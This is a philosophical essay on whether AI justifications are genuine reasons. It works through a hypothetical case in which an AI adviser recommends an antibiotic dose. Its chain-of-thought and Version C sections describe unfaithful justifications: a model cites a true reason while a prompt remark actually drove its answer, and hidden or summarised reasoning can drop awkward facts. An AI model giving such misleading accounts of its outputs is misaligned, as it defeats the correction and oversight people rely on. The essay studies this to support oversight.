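# Whether unverified machine justifications count as reasons for correction, oversight and trust

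## What is a reason, and what kinds of justification do machines give?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often justify what they write. A model might cite a test result when it recommends a treatment, or describe the bug it was fixing when it edits a program. A machine justification is any text in which a model supports its own answer or action. People rely on these justifications to correct models, oversee them and decide whether to believe them. But some contain mistakes, some make claims that nobody has checked, and some do not report what produced the answer. Whether people should treat them as reasons is partly a philosophical question, about what a reason is, and partly an empirical one, about how the text relates to the computation behind it.

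In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist is reviewing a prescription with an AI adviser, a language model with access to the patient's record. The drug is an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys, so if they work poorly, it builds up in the blood and can do harm. The adviser writes, "lower the dose, because kidney function is reduced". How the pharmacist should treat the words after "because" depends on which sense of "reason" is meant.

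### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason by the questions they answer. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing or doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone based a belief or action. An explanatory reason is whatever explains why something happened, whether or not it counted in favour of what happened.

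Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons usually coincide, which is why we can use one word for all three. They differ in a case adapted from the encyclopedia. Jo is running down the street because her watch is fast and she wrongly thinks she is late for work. Her motivating reason is that she is late, which is false. Her running is explained by her belief that she is late, which the fast watch caused. A thunderstorm is also about to break, which is a good normative reason to run, but Jo hasn't noticed it. So it is true both that Jo has a good reason to run and that she is running for no good reason.

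One normative reason can outweigh another. The patient's weak kidneys count in favour of a lower dose, while a severe infection counts against it, because a low dose might fail to clear the infection. So the adviser could cite a genuine reason and still give bad advice. Philosophers mostly hold that normative reasons are facts, since only what is true can count in favour of anything. Many also recognise "subjective" reasons, which are beliefs that might make an action reasonable even if they are false. If a misprinted laboratory report makes a pharmacist believe that a patient's kidneys are weak, the pharmacist has a subjective reason to lower the dose but no objective one.

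Explanatory reasons are the easiest for machines to supply and often the least useful. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) criticise agents that learn from human feedback, by trial and error, to maximise a reward signal. They object that such an agent can offer no real justification for a decision beyond the uninformative fact that it maximised the reward. That fact may explain the decision, but it doesn't justify it to the person affected. It is harder to settle whether a model also has motivating reasons, which are considerations in the light of which it acts. The answer depends in part on whether a machine can enter what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, where speakers justify and challenge claims.

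### Having grounds and using them

The theory of justified belief also distinguishes what supports a belief from what brought it about. Silva and Oliveira give the standard definitions in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*. A person has justification to believe something if she has sufficient reasons to believe it, even if she doesn't believe it. She justifiedly believes it if she also believes it and her belief is connected in the right way to those reasons.

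In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri uses two jurors to illustrate the difference between having good evidence for a belief and basing the belief on that evidence. Both have followed a trial closely and have good evidence that the defendant, Mr. Mansour, is guilty. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both beliefs are true, but only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty.

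Turri argues that even this is too simple, because people can use good grounds badly. Another juror, Miss Improper, does reason from the motive, the earlier threat, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but she thinks they make guilt overwhelmingly likely because she read it in her tea leaves. In another example, two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play them. Both conclude from these premises that the Spurs will win, but one of them uses a rule that would let him draw any conclusion, so it is luck that he reached this one.

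Accounts differ on what it takes for a belief to be based on a ground. Silva and Oliveira describe one family of accounts on which the ground must cause the belief, and another on which the believer must think that the ground is good evidence. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) adds an account on which the believer must be disposed to give up the belief if the ground no longer holds, and one that depends on what the believer would say in defence of the belief. These tests tend to agree for people, but they could easily give different results for a machine. For example, a machine adviser might always cite the patient's kidneys when a pharmacist asks for its reason, yet give the same advice if the kidneys turned out to be healthy. It would pass the test of what it would say in defence of the belief but fail the test of giving the belief up.

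Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, but the distinction also applies to answers. A patient's record can contain good grounds for a model's answer even when something else produced that answer.

### The texts a user may see

The pharmacist might find any of three different texts beside the adviser's recommendation, and she may not be able to tell from the wording which one she has.

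The chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer while working on a problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) formalizes this in two steps. Given a question x, the model first generates reasoning r with probability p(r | x), and then an answer y with probability p(y | x, r). Because the answer depends on the reasoning, writing the reasoning out can improve the answer. But the answer also depends on x, so something in the question can affect the answer without passing through the reasoning.

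A chain of thought can help a model produce an answer without being a report of how the model produced it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and, in each interval, can read the board and add one word. This person would write whatever helped in the next interval, and much of the work would never reach the board. The paper also describes a program that computes a series known as the Catalan numbers by writing 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and finally 42. The program needs every earlier number to compute 42, but the list does not reveal the rule. The program could even add ten to each number as it writes and subtract ten as it reads. It would work just as well, but the list would badly mislead a reader. Experiments are needed to determine how often a chain of thought falls short as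 a report.

Most users of the leading commercial models see only a summary of the chain of thought, or nothing. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 leave the thinking text blank by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and returns a summary only when a developer opts in. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. OpenAI does make the unedited text available for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers what to do with it. If the adviser's chain of thought mentioned an awkward fact and the summarising model left it out, the pharmacist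 would have no way to tell.

An after-the-fact justification is one that the model writes after giving its answer. Here the order in Sun's notation is reversed. The model generates the answer y from the question x, and then an explanation z with probability p(z | x, y), so the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares such explanations with chains of thought, asked models for an answer and then one to three sentences on why it "follows from the context". This is a request for normative reasons, meaning considerations that support the answer. A model could comply perfectly without telling the reader what led to the answer.

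The adviser states its advice first and gives the reason after "because", so the reason looks like an after-the-fact justification. But the same remark about the kidneys may have appeared earlier, in a chain of thought that the pharmacist never sees.

### Flawed, unverified and unfaithful justifications

Complaints about machine justifications often conflate three independent defects. We can vary the dosing case so that each defect occurs without the other two.

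A flawed justification has a false premise or a step that does not follow. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) sorts chains of thought by whether all the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. It uses "confabulation" for inventing a premise to support an answer, and "non-entailment" for giving true premises and then a conclusion they do not support. In one experiment, the researchers altered the internal activity of small models to push them towards wrong answers. One model, pushed to accept an implausible sentence about sport, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. That text is flawed, and it is also a poor guide to what produced the answer, which was the researchers' intervention. Examples like this help explain why people treat flawed reasoning and a misleading account of an answer's cause as the same defect.

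In version A of the dosing case, the laboratory reported an ordinary creatinine level of 82. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.) The adviser misread the figure as 182 and therefore recommended a lower dose. The pharmacist checks the justification against the laboratory report and finds the error. The justification is flawed, but it is an accurate account of what led to the advice.

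An unverified justification is one that nobody has checked yet, whether or not anyone could check it now. The term describes what people know, so it stops applying once someone checks the justification, though checking doesn't change whether the premises are true. Checking may take a minute if it requires only a patient's record, or several years if it requires a clinical trial.

In version B the adviser reads the blood test correctly. Kidney function is slightly down, too little to matter by itself. The adviser's fuller justification adds that another medicine the patient takes slows the removal of the antibiotic, so even a slight reduction calls for a lower dose. Nobody has confirmed this drug interaction. If it is real and did lead to the advice, then the premises are true, the conclusion follows and the report is accurate, but nobody has the evidence to say so. The pharmacist cannot tell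 version B from a case in which the interaction does not exist.

A justification is unfaithful when it does not report what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this for chains of thought in terms of how information reaches the answer. Let P be the prompt (the text the model receives), C the chain of thought and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that settles the answer travels from P through C to A, whereas unfaithful reasoning has a shortcut from P straight to A. One test for the shortcut is whether the prompt still carries much information about the answer once the chain of thought is known. If the chain of thought is complete, the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.

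In Version C, the adviser takes a shortcut. The blood test shows seriously reduced kidney function, the adviser cites it, and the pharmacist confirms both the result and the hospital's rule that such patients need less of the drug. But the adviser's answer came from a doctor's remark, typed into the prompt, that the dose "looks high". Without that remark, the adviser would have left the dose alone despite the blood test. The stated reason is a good one, and the pharmacist has confirmed that it is true, but it played no part in the adviser's answer, just as the trial evidence played no part in Miss Not's verdict.

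| Version | What happened | Flawed | Unverified | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The adviser misread the blood test, and the pharmacist found the error | Yes | No | No |
| B | The advice rests on a real drug interaction that nobody has confirmed | No | Yes | No |
| C | The stated reason is true and confirmed, but a remark in the prompt produced the answer | No | No | Yes |

Real cases will often combine these defects. Version A is flawed, and it is also unverified until the pharmacist opens the report. None of the defects has to show in the writing. Sun distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable it seems to readers, and from its utility, which is whether it helps them do what they are trying to do. Improving one of these can worsen another. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes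 a prompting style that made models' explanations of their own answers more like human ones but less faithful.

### What correction, oversight and trust require

Correction means finding what is wrong with an answer and getting it changed. To do that, the pharmacist needs a claim definite enough to be wrong. Version A gives her one. She points to the 82, the adviser redoes the calculation, and the recommendation changes. So a justification can be useful for correction because its mistake is visible. If the adviser had written only that a lower dose "seems prudent", she would have had no specific claim to challenge.

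The pharmacist also needs the answer to depend on the stated reason. Suppose the adviser in version C is asked about a patient with healthy kidneys, with the doctor's remark still in the prompt. If the pharmacist objects that the kidneys are fine, the adviser may well agree and still recommend the lower dose for some new reason, because the recommendation did not depend on the kidneys. In version B, she may have no evidence with which to dispute the unconfirmed interaction.

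An overseer is a person or body that checks a model and has the power to stop or change it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes this work in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A hospital's overseer wants to know how the adviser will behave beyond the single patient, such as next month on another ward. Version C is arguably the most worrying of the three for this purpose, although it is the only one in which the pharmacist can confirm that the advice was right. An adviser that lowers doses whenever a doctor complains about them will eventually undertreat someone's infection, and a plausible paragraph about kidneys would hide the pattern. The overseer therefore wants explanatory reasons, unless a long enough record of good results can replace them.

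At the pharmacy counter, trust is a decision about whether to believe that this dose is too high and act on it, so what matters is whatever bears on the dose. In version C, the pharmacist has looked at the blood test and the hospital's rule, and she now has her own normative reason to lower the dose. She could reasonably say that where the adviser got the idea doesn't matter for this patient. In version A, trusting the adviser without checking would have left an infection undertreated. Version B is harder because she cannot check the interaction before the next dose is due. She has to decide how much weight to give the adviser's word, and a fluent justification does not settle that.

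The requirements for correction, oversight and trust overlap. UK AISI expects the quality of oversight to determine how much people can trust advanced systems, and the pharmacist's case suggests why. If she consults the adviser forty times in a shift, she cannot open forty laboratory reports. For most of those patients she relies on the adviser's usual behaviour, so she has as much reason as the overseer to care whether a stray remark in the prompt can change the dose. The standard may also depend on whether a person or a machine gives the justification. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of a host who serves a vegan lunch and explains only that it seemed right. Most guests would accept that, but they would want more from a machine that gave the same explanation.

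## Can a mistaken justification still be a reason?

In version A, the adviser recommended a lower dose because it had misread a creatinine level of 82 as 182. Philosophers have long argued about human mistakes of this kind. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin, and asked whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

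Williams saw a case for both answers. It sounds very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. But if he drinks it, we can explain his action as we would any other done for a reason, by saying that he wanted gin and thought this was gin. The explanation would have the same form if his belief were true. Williams concluded that the man has no reason to drink it. On his account, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person wrongly believes that the action would satisfy it. He added that the man is still acting rationally, relative to his false belief.

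### Three views of false reasons

*Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality* (Alvarez 2016) defends factualism, the view that all reasons are facts. A factualist can say that the man with the petrol acts on something he treats as a reason, though it isn't one. In version A, the patient's creatinine is not 182, so on this view the adviser has cited no reason. The fact that the adviser misread the report explains the advice but doesn't favour a lower dose.

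Derek Parfit agreed that reasons come from facts, but he thought that rationality depends on beliefs. *Rationality and Reasons* (Parfit 2001) gives the example of a hotel guest who wrongly believes that the building is on fire. The guest may be rational to jump into the canal, but has no reason to. If a dangerous treatment would save your life and you don't know that, you have most reason to take it, although taking it would be irrational. Parfit later said that people have an "apparent reason" when they hold a belief whose truth would give them a reason. If the adviser has beliefs, its misreading gave it an apparent reason to recommend a lower dose. A pharmacist with no cause to doubt the adviser might also be rational to follow it, but she would still have no reason to lower the dose.

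Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, retells the petrol story, in which a party guest called Bernie believes his glass of petrol contains gin and tonic, and tries to identify Bernie's reason. He imagines a well-meaning bystander who knows all the facts and lists the pros and cons of taking a sip. The bystander would list the petrol as a con but would not list Bernie's belief as a pro, since Bernie's ignorance doesn't make the sip a better idea. Yet we would expect Bernie to drink and be puzzled if he didn't. Schroeder concludes that subjective reasons are not just the objective reasons a person knows about. Bernie has a subjective reason to take a sip, namely that the glass contains gin and tonic, but no objective reason.

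Jonathan Dancy holds that people can act for a reason that is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejects an older view that motivating reasons are mental states, because it must be possible to act for a good reason, and good reasons are not usually mental states. When Othello decides to kill Desdemona, he thinks about her supposed infidelity, not about his own beliefs. On Dancy's view, his reason is that she has been unfaithful, although she hasn't. Peter Unger complained that such claims sound inconsistent. It is strange to say that someone's reason was that the shop was about to close, but that it wasn't.

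Schroeder has a plausible reply. Before Bernie learns the truth, he would say that his reason for drinking is that this is a gin and tonic. Afterwards he would say that his reason was that he believed it was. His reason hasn't changed, but he can no longer state it in the old way without implying that the glass contains gin. Similarly, the pharmacist can say of version A that the adviser went by the creatinine level and got it wrong, so she knows where to look for the error.

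All three views imply that nothing about the patient's creatinine in version A favours a lower dose. They disagree about whether to call the false premise a reason, and the answer depends partly on what we want reasons for. John Hyman, replying to Dancy in *Acting for reasons* (2011), distinguishes reasons as premises from which someone's deliberation proceeds from reasons as facts that guide someone. A premise can be false, and a person can proceed from it without believing it, but nobody can be guided by a fact without knowing it. The idea of a premise is useful for machines because we can apply it without deciding whether they believe anything. The figure of 182 is a premise of the adviser's justification, so the pharmacist can challenge it, but she needs a fact to choose the dose.

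*Motivating Reason to Slow the Factive Turn* goes further, arguing that if motivating reasons need not be facts, normative reasons need not be facts either. Even if this is right, it probably does not help version A once the pharmacist has read the laboratory report, because she no longer believes the false figure.

### Whose beliefs matter?

Apparent reasons face a difficulty that becomes more serious when one party advises another. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, points out that an apparent reason is only a truth about what someone would have reason to do if certain beliefs were correct. There are endless truths of this kind, and you can ignore the ones that depend on a stranger's beliefs. Why should such a truth matter when the beliefs are your own?

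This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that the adviser's apparent reason could count for the pharmacist. Even if the adviser had one, that would mean only that there would be reason to lower the dose if the level really were 182. The pharmacist can see that it is 82, so she can disregard the apparent reason. It may make the adviser's mistake more excusable, but it gives her no reason to lower the dose.

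Before she opens the report, though, she doesn't have the facts, so she can't decide by them alone. Kiesewetter discusses Parfit's own example of this problem. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and rescuers don't know which. They can flood one shaft, which is equally likely to save everyone or kill everyone, or flood both and certainly save ninety. Someone who knew all the facts would flood the empty shaft. The rescuers should flood both, even though no fully informed person would choose that. Gibbons takes a related view of reasons themselves. Suppose you want milk and think you have some in the refrigerator, but you don't. He argues that whether you have a reason to go to the shop and whether it would be reasonable to go should get the same answer, because both depend on the evidence available to you.

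The pharmacist can accept much of this without treating the adviser's error as a reason. The adviser's statement is part of her evidence, so it affects what she may reasonably do before she checks, but whether the patient's kidneys favour a lower dose depends on how well they actually work.

### Mistakes that make no difference

Some false premises do little harm. Suppose the patient's creatinine is 182 and the adviser misreads it as 192. The justification is flawed, but the advice is still good, and the true figure supports it too.

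Philosophers disagree about whether someone can know a conclusion by inferring it from a false premise. *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* considers someone with a seven o'clock meeting who checks his expensive watch in mid-afternoon. The watch is two minutes fast, so his belief about the exact time is false, yet he seems to know that he isn't late. Some philosophers conclude that a false belief can be an essential part of how someone comes to know something. The paper argues instead that knowledge by inference needs true premises. Either the person doesn't know the conclusion, or his knowledge rests on a related true belief, such as the belief that it is about three o'clock.

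The second explanation suits the misread 192. The adviser could have relied on the weaker premise that creatinine is well above normal, which is true. In Version A, weakening "creatinine is 182" to "creatinine is raised" still leaves a false premise, because 82 is an ordinary result. So when a pharmacist finds an error in a justification, she should ask whether a nearby true premise would support the same advice before rejecting it. But if the adviser offers that premise only after she objects, she learns that the advice is defensible, but not whether the adviser had relied on that premise.

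### How a genuine reason can be defeated

A justification can also lose its force while every statement in it remains true. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways this happens. A rebutting defeater is a reason to accept the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the ground and the conclusion without supporting the opposite. In his example of undercutting, an object looks red, which is a reason to think that it is red. If you then learn that a red light is shining on it, its looking red is no longer a reason to think so, though it might still be red.

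*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who finds footprints by the window and a laptop missing, and infers a burglary. A friend then sends a message apologising for having borrowed the laptop. In Pollock's terms, the message rebuts the conclusion because it supports a different explanation. If a neighbour had instead mentioned that the window cleaner came that morning, this would have undercut the footprints as evidence of a burglary, but the laptop would still be missing.

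Now suppose the patient's creatinine really is 182 and the adviser reads it correctly. If a more direct test of kidney function comes back normal, it rebuts the claim that the kidneys are weak, and the pharmacist can leave the dose alone. If she instead notices that the patient takes trimethoprim, that undercuts the evidence for the claim, because this drug can raise creatinine without affecting how well the kidneys filter. She still doesn't know whether the kidneys are healthy, so she needs another test.

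The creatinine level was still a genuine reason to suspect weak kidneys. A pharmacist who lowered the dose before learning about the trimethoprim would have acted well on the evidence she had. If she learns about the trimethoprim but then finds out that the patient stopped taking it a month ago, the defeater is gone and the high reading is again a reason to suspect weak kidneys.

When a conclusion is about what to do, a rebutting defeater may leave the original reason in place. A severe infection can rebut the conclusion that the dose should be lowered, but the kidneys are still weak, so the pharmacist should still watch for signs that the drug is building up.

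In version A, the patient never had a creatinine level of 182, so there was no such reason to be defeated later. But the adviser did say the level was 182, and if the adviser usually reads reports correctly, that statement was some evidence about the patient. The laboratory report defeats that evidence. How much such a statement should count before anyone checks it depends partly on probability and on how easily a model can write persuasive text for a false conclusion.

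### Does bad reasoning still count as reasoning?

In version A, the adviser starts from a false premise, but the step from a high creatinine level to a lower dose makes sense. Another adviser might read the 82 correctly and then recommend a lower dose because the level is 82, even though that conclusion doesn't follow. We might say that this adviser reasoned badly, or that it didn't reason at all.

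The philosopher Paul Boghossian has proposed that to infer a conclusion, a reasoner must take the premises to support it and draw it because of this. This condition separates reasoning from a mere sequence of thoughts. Someone who thinks about rain and then happens to think about a dentist's appointment hasn't inferred anything. Boghossian doesn't require a reasoner to form a further thought about her own thoughts. But taking the premises to support the conclusion is something she does, which is why others can hold her responsible for doing it poorly.

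Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that people who mistake bad premises for good support are still reasoning. A mathematics teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a student's work doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Similarly, someone who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing the stick. Mistaken inferences also count as inferences on two other theories they examine. On the first, a mind infers when it follows a formal rule built into it, and the rule could be a bad one, such as concluding from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass is wet" that it rained. On the second, inference is judging that a new case resembles earlier ones. A lioness that has learned that giraffes stuck in sand are easy prey might attack one when the sand is slightly too shallow and get kicked in the head, but she has still made an inference.

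This argument persuasively shows that a flawed justification could express real reasoning, so the pharmacist can't dismiss the adviser as a non-reasoner just because it made a mistake. It doesn't settle whether language models reason. Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that they do, arguing that models, if they think at all, probably only associate one idea with another.

Gottlieb and colleagues classify a transition between thoughts by how it can change. If someone eats lutefisk (a dish of dried fish) and then gets sick, the taste may keep making her feel ill even after she learns that poison on the fish was the cause. Arguments don't remove an association like this. It fades if she repeatedly tastes the fish without getting sick, or if she comes to connect the taste with something pleasant. Gottlieb and colleagues think training changes models in much the same way. A model that has learned to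 follow "sleep" with "furiously" stops doing so after training on enough text in which the words rarely occur together. Training on human ratings works like reward and punishment.

Conversation is harder to fit into this picture, because users do seem to give models reasons. A model shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like association, but they reply that a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They think that a model's beliefs, if it has any, lie in its weights, so nothing a user types can become a belief. And a consideration that the model doesn't believe can't be its motivating reason. On this argument, when the pharmacist points to the 82, she gives the adviser a normative reason to change its advice, but the adviser can't change it for that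 reason.

Lasting beliefs may well need lasting changes to the weights, but it is less clear that every belief does. A person with severe amnesia might forget an argument within a minute, but we would still say that it had persuaded him for that minute. Similarly, the pharmacist's correction affects the adviser's next answer through the model's temporary internal activity.

Floridi and colleagues deny that models reason at all, even badly. They allow that a model performs an inference when it chooses the next word, but only a statistical one. In their view, a model learns which words tend to follow which, and its output takes the form of explanation because people's writing is full of explanations. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning might mention a weak battery and thickened oil, then call the battery the most likely cause. A mechanic might reach the same answer by comparing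 the possible causes, but Floridi and colleagues argue that the model has learned that people often finish such answers by naming the most likely cause. If they are right, the word "because" in the adviser's advice is part of a familiar pattern, and the adviser hasn't taken one thing to support another.

They consider the objection that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tasks, and reply that the models have seen many similar problems and often fail when a puzzle changes slightly. But much of their evidence comes from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models are far more capable, so the reply is weaker than it was. They also argue that the process is statistical throughout. That doesn't settle whether models reason, since one could describe a mathematician's brain as cells exchanging signals without showing that she doesn't reason. Gottlieb and colleagues, who also doubt that models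 reason, explicitly decline to argue that because models only predict words, they can't think.

So it remains open whether the adviser reasons. Fortunately, the pharmacist can often use its justification without knowing.

### The hearer's reason and the speaker's own

If the patient's kidney function is reduced, that fact favours a lower dose of this antibiotic, whoever or whatever reports it. Schroeder's bystander would list the patient's kidney function when advising on the dose, but she wouldn't need to list whether the pharmacist heard about it from a nurse, a printed label or a program that strings medical phrases together at random. The source does affect how readily the pharmacist should believe the report.

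Another of Schroeder's examples shows what a justification can do for its hearer. Ronnie and Freddie both like dancing, but only Freddie knows there will be dancing at a party tonight. The dancing is a reason for both of them to go, but only Freddie can go for that reason. If someone tells Ronnie about the dancing, he can too. The adviser can do the same for a pharmacist who hasn't looked at the blood test. The patient's weak kidneys were already a reason to lower the dose, and once the pharmacist has learned about them and confirmed the result, she can lower it for that reason.

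This is also why it is useful for the adviser to state a reason, which gives the pharmacist something definite to weigh even if she can't yet confirm it. If the adviser had written only "lower the dose", she would have had to trust it without knowing its reason or start her own investigation. Williams noted that people sometimes act because they trust an authority who tells them there is some reason to act, even though they don't know what it is. He regarded such cases as secondary to those in which a person acts on a definite consideration.

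The condition of the patient's kidneys is the adviser's own reason only if it also played the right part in producing the advice. In version C, the pharmacist has confirmed that condition, and it is a reason for her to lower the dose, but it wasn't the adviser's own reason because the adviser responded to the doctor's remark. In version A, if we follow Dancy and assume that the adviser can have reasons, the creatinine level of 182 was the adviser's own reason, but it gave the pharmacist no reason to lower the dose.

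Given this distinction, something incapable of reasoning can still supply a reason, because the hearer's reason is a fact about the patient. This answers one objection to machine justifications, but an overseer may learn nothing from that fact about what the adviser responds to. The distinction also leaves open whether offering someone a reason, in the full sense, involves commitment and entitlement as well as saying something true.

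On Williams's account, the adviser itself can have normative reasons only if it has motivations that the action would serve, so a device that wants nothing has no reason to do anything. Watkins (2024), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, rejects the common assumption that normative reasons apply only to agents. He argues that there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound when there is smoke, and for Venus flytraps to close around their prey. If he is right, the patient's weak kidneys could be a reason for the adviser to recommend a lower dose, even if the adviser is not an agent. This would be a problem for theories that define normative reasons in terms of good practical reasoning, since smoke detectors don't reason.

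A sceptic could reply that the smoke is really a reason for people to want the alarm to sound. But even if Watkins is right, a reason for a device to act may not be what causes it to act. Suppose a loose wire sets off a smoke detector while there is also a fire in the kitchen. There is a reason for the detector to sound, and the people in the house should leave. They should also get the wire fixed, because the detector would have gone off even without the fire.

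## Must whoever gives a reason be answerable for it?

Once a pharmacist has confirmed that a patient's kidneys are weak, she can lower the dose without trusting the adviser. Until then, she has only the adviser's word. If a colleague had told her the same thing, she could ask how he knew, tell others that she had it from him, and go back to him if he turned out to be wrong. He would be answerable, meaning that others could demand his reasons and he would have to defend, revise or withdraw what he said. One philosophical tradition holds that anyone who gives a reason becomes answerable for it in this way.

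### Sellars and the space of reasons

The tradition goes back to Wilfrid Sellars's essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Sellars argued that when we call someone's state knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing what goes on in her head. A complete account of a doctor's brain might explain why she said that the kidneys were weak, but it wouldn't show whether she was justified in saying so.

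A hospital analyser takes a blood sample and prints "82". It responds to creatinine more accurately than any person could, but it can't draw conclusions from the number or defend it. The scientist who signs the report knows that 82 rules out 182 and that a spoiled sample would make the figure worthless, and she can reply to a doctor who doubts it. She can also be at fault for an error, whereas the analyser can only malfunction. On Sellars's view, the chemistry in the analyser causes the number to appear, and the number becomes a reason when someone can use it to justify a claim.

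### How Brandom keeps score

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's idea, describes giving and asking for reasons as a game in which the players keep score on each other. Each speaker's score lists her commitments, or what she must stand by, and her entitlements, or what she has a right to claim.

The game begins when someone makes a claim and so takes on a commitment, which extends to what follows from the claim. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, give Brandom's example of a person who says an object is made wholly of copper. She ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. Brandom thinks understanding the word "copper" consists in mastering links like these. Some links lead to action, so a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run hasn't grasped what the words mean.

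The listeners then update the score, and may list commitments the speaker hasn't noticed, because what follows from a claim depends on what else is true. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) discusses another of Brandom's examples, in which "it's red" suggests that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry isn't. Brandom therefore distinguishes the commitments a speaker acknowledges from those that follow from what she has said, whether or not she sees that they do. Listeners also decide whether she is entitled to her claim. They usually assume she is until someone has grounds for doubt, and meanwhile they can repeat the claim and refer anyone who questions it to her.

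A listener can challenge the speaker by asking for support or by pointing to something incompatible with the claim. If the speaker has no good answer, she loses her entitlement to the claim but remains committed to it until she withdraws it. She can defend the claim with a further claim, which brings commitments of its own, or withdraw it. To withdraw it properly, she must also withdraw whatever depended on it.

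Version A of the dosing case, in which the adviser misread a creatinine level of 82 as 182, fits this pattern if we treat the adviser for now as a speaker like any other. Suppose the adviser has also recommended a lower dose of a second drug because of the same misreading.

| Move | What happens | What the adviser must stand by | Is it entitled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The adviser recommends lower doses of both drugs because kidney function is reduced | The claim about the kidneys and both recommendations | Yes, by default |
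| Request for support | The pharmacist asks how it knows, and it cites a creatinine level of 182 | The same, plus the figure | Yes, until someone finds a conflict |
| Challenge | She points out that the laboratory reported 82 | The same as before | No |
| Withdrawal | The adviser gives up the figure and everything that rested on it | None of these claims | The question no longer arises |

If the adviser withdrew the figure but left the second drug at the lower dose, it would still be committed to a dose it couldn't defend. The pharmacist would have to notice this herself, since the adviser wouldn't mention the second drug when apologizing for the misreading.

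In version B, the adviser cites a drug interaction that is real but unconfirmed. If the pharmacist asks for evidence and the adviser has none, it is no longer entitled to make the claim, even though the claim is true. Its lack of evidence doesn't mean the interaction doesn't exist, so the pharmacist still has to decide what to do about the next dose.

Version C is harder for Brandom's account. A doctor's remark in the prompt produced the answer, but the stated reason is true and the adviser could defend it against every challenge. Scorekeepers track what speakers say and what follows from it, so they would never record the remark. A question about a patient with healthy kidneys might still expose the problem, because the advice would conflict with the stated reason. But people can be fully answerable for reasons that never motivated them, as barristers are when they argue a case they privately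 doubt. Making a machine answerable for its justifications therefore wouldn't by itself make them faithful.

### Are machines players or tools?

Some philosophers hold that language models are only sophisticated tools. On this view, we use a model's output as a premise, as we use a thermometer reading, but the model makes no commitment by producing it. Whoever draws a conclusion from the output must answer for that conclusion. A doctor who passes on a diagnosis from a system whose workings she can't check has therefore taken on a commitment she may be unable to meet.

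Sparrow and Flenady defend a strong version of the view that whoever gives a reason must be answerable for it. Following Brandom, they argue that making a claim is an action for which the speaker is responsible. Most writers on AI ethics agree that machines can't be morally responsible for anything. If they are right, machines can't make claims either. Unless a person vouches for what a machine produces, nobody has testified to it, which Sparrow and Flenady call a "testimony gap".

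Some writers compare machine output with Brandom's parrot, which is trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. The parrot is reliable in the way a measuring instrument is, but it doesn't understand what calling something red rules out. When a manufacturer or a chief pharmacist vouches for the machine, its output becomes a claim that someone has made. If the advice proves wrong, whoever vouched for it is still answerable. Having relied on the machine may excuse the mistake, but it doesn't justify the claim.

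Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machine statements, in and of themselves, give us no reason for belief or action. Taken at face value, this is too strong. If the parrot has been right about red things a thousand times, its squawk is a good reason to expect something red, and Sparrow and Flenady accept that we can draw this inference. But we can't ask the parrot to defend its claim. Similarly, the pharmacist may have evidence from both her colleague and the adviser, but only the colleague is answerable for what he said.

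They add that a chatbot can explain that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red light or take the blame for failing to. The claim about stopping is weakening, since some conversational systems now have bodies and act on their surroundings, but the claim about blame doesn't depend on what a machine can do.

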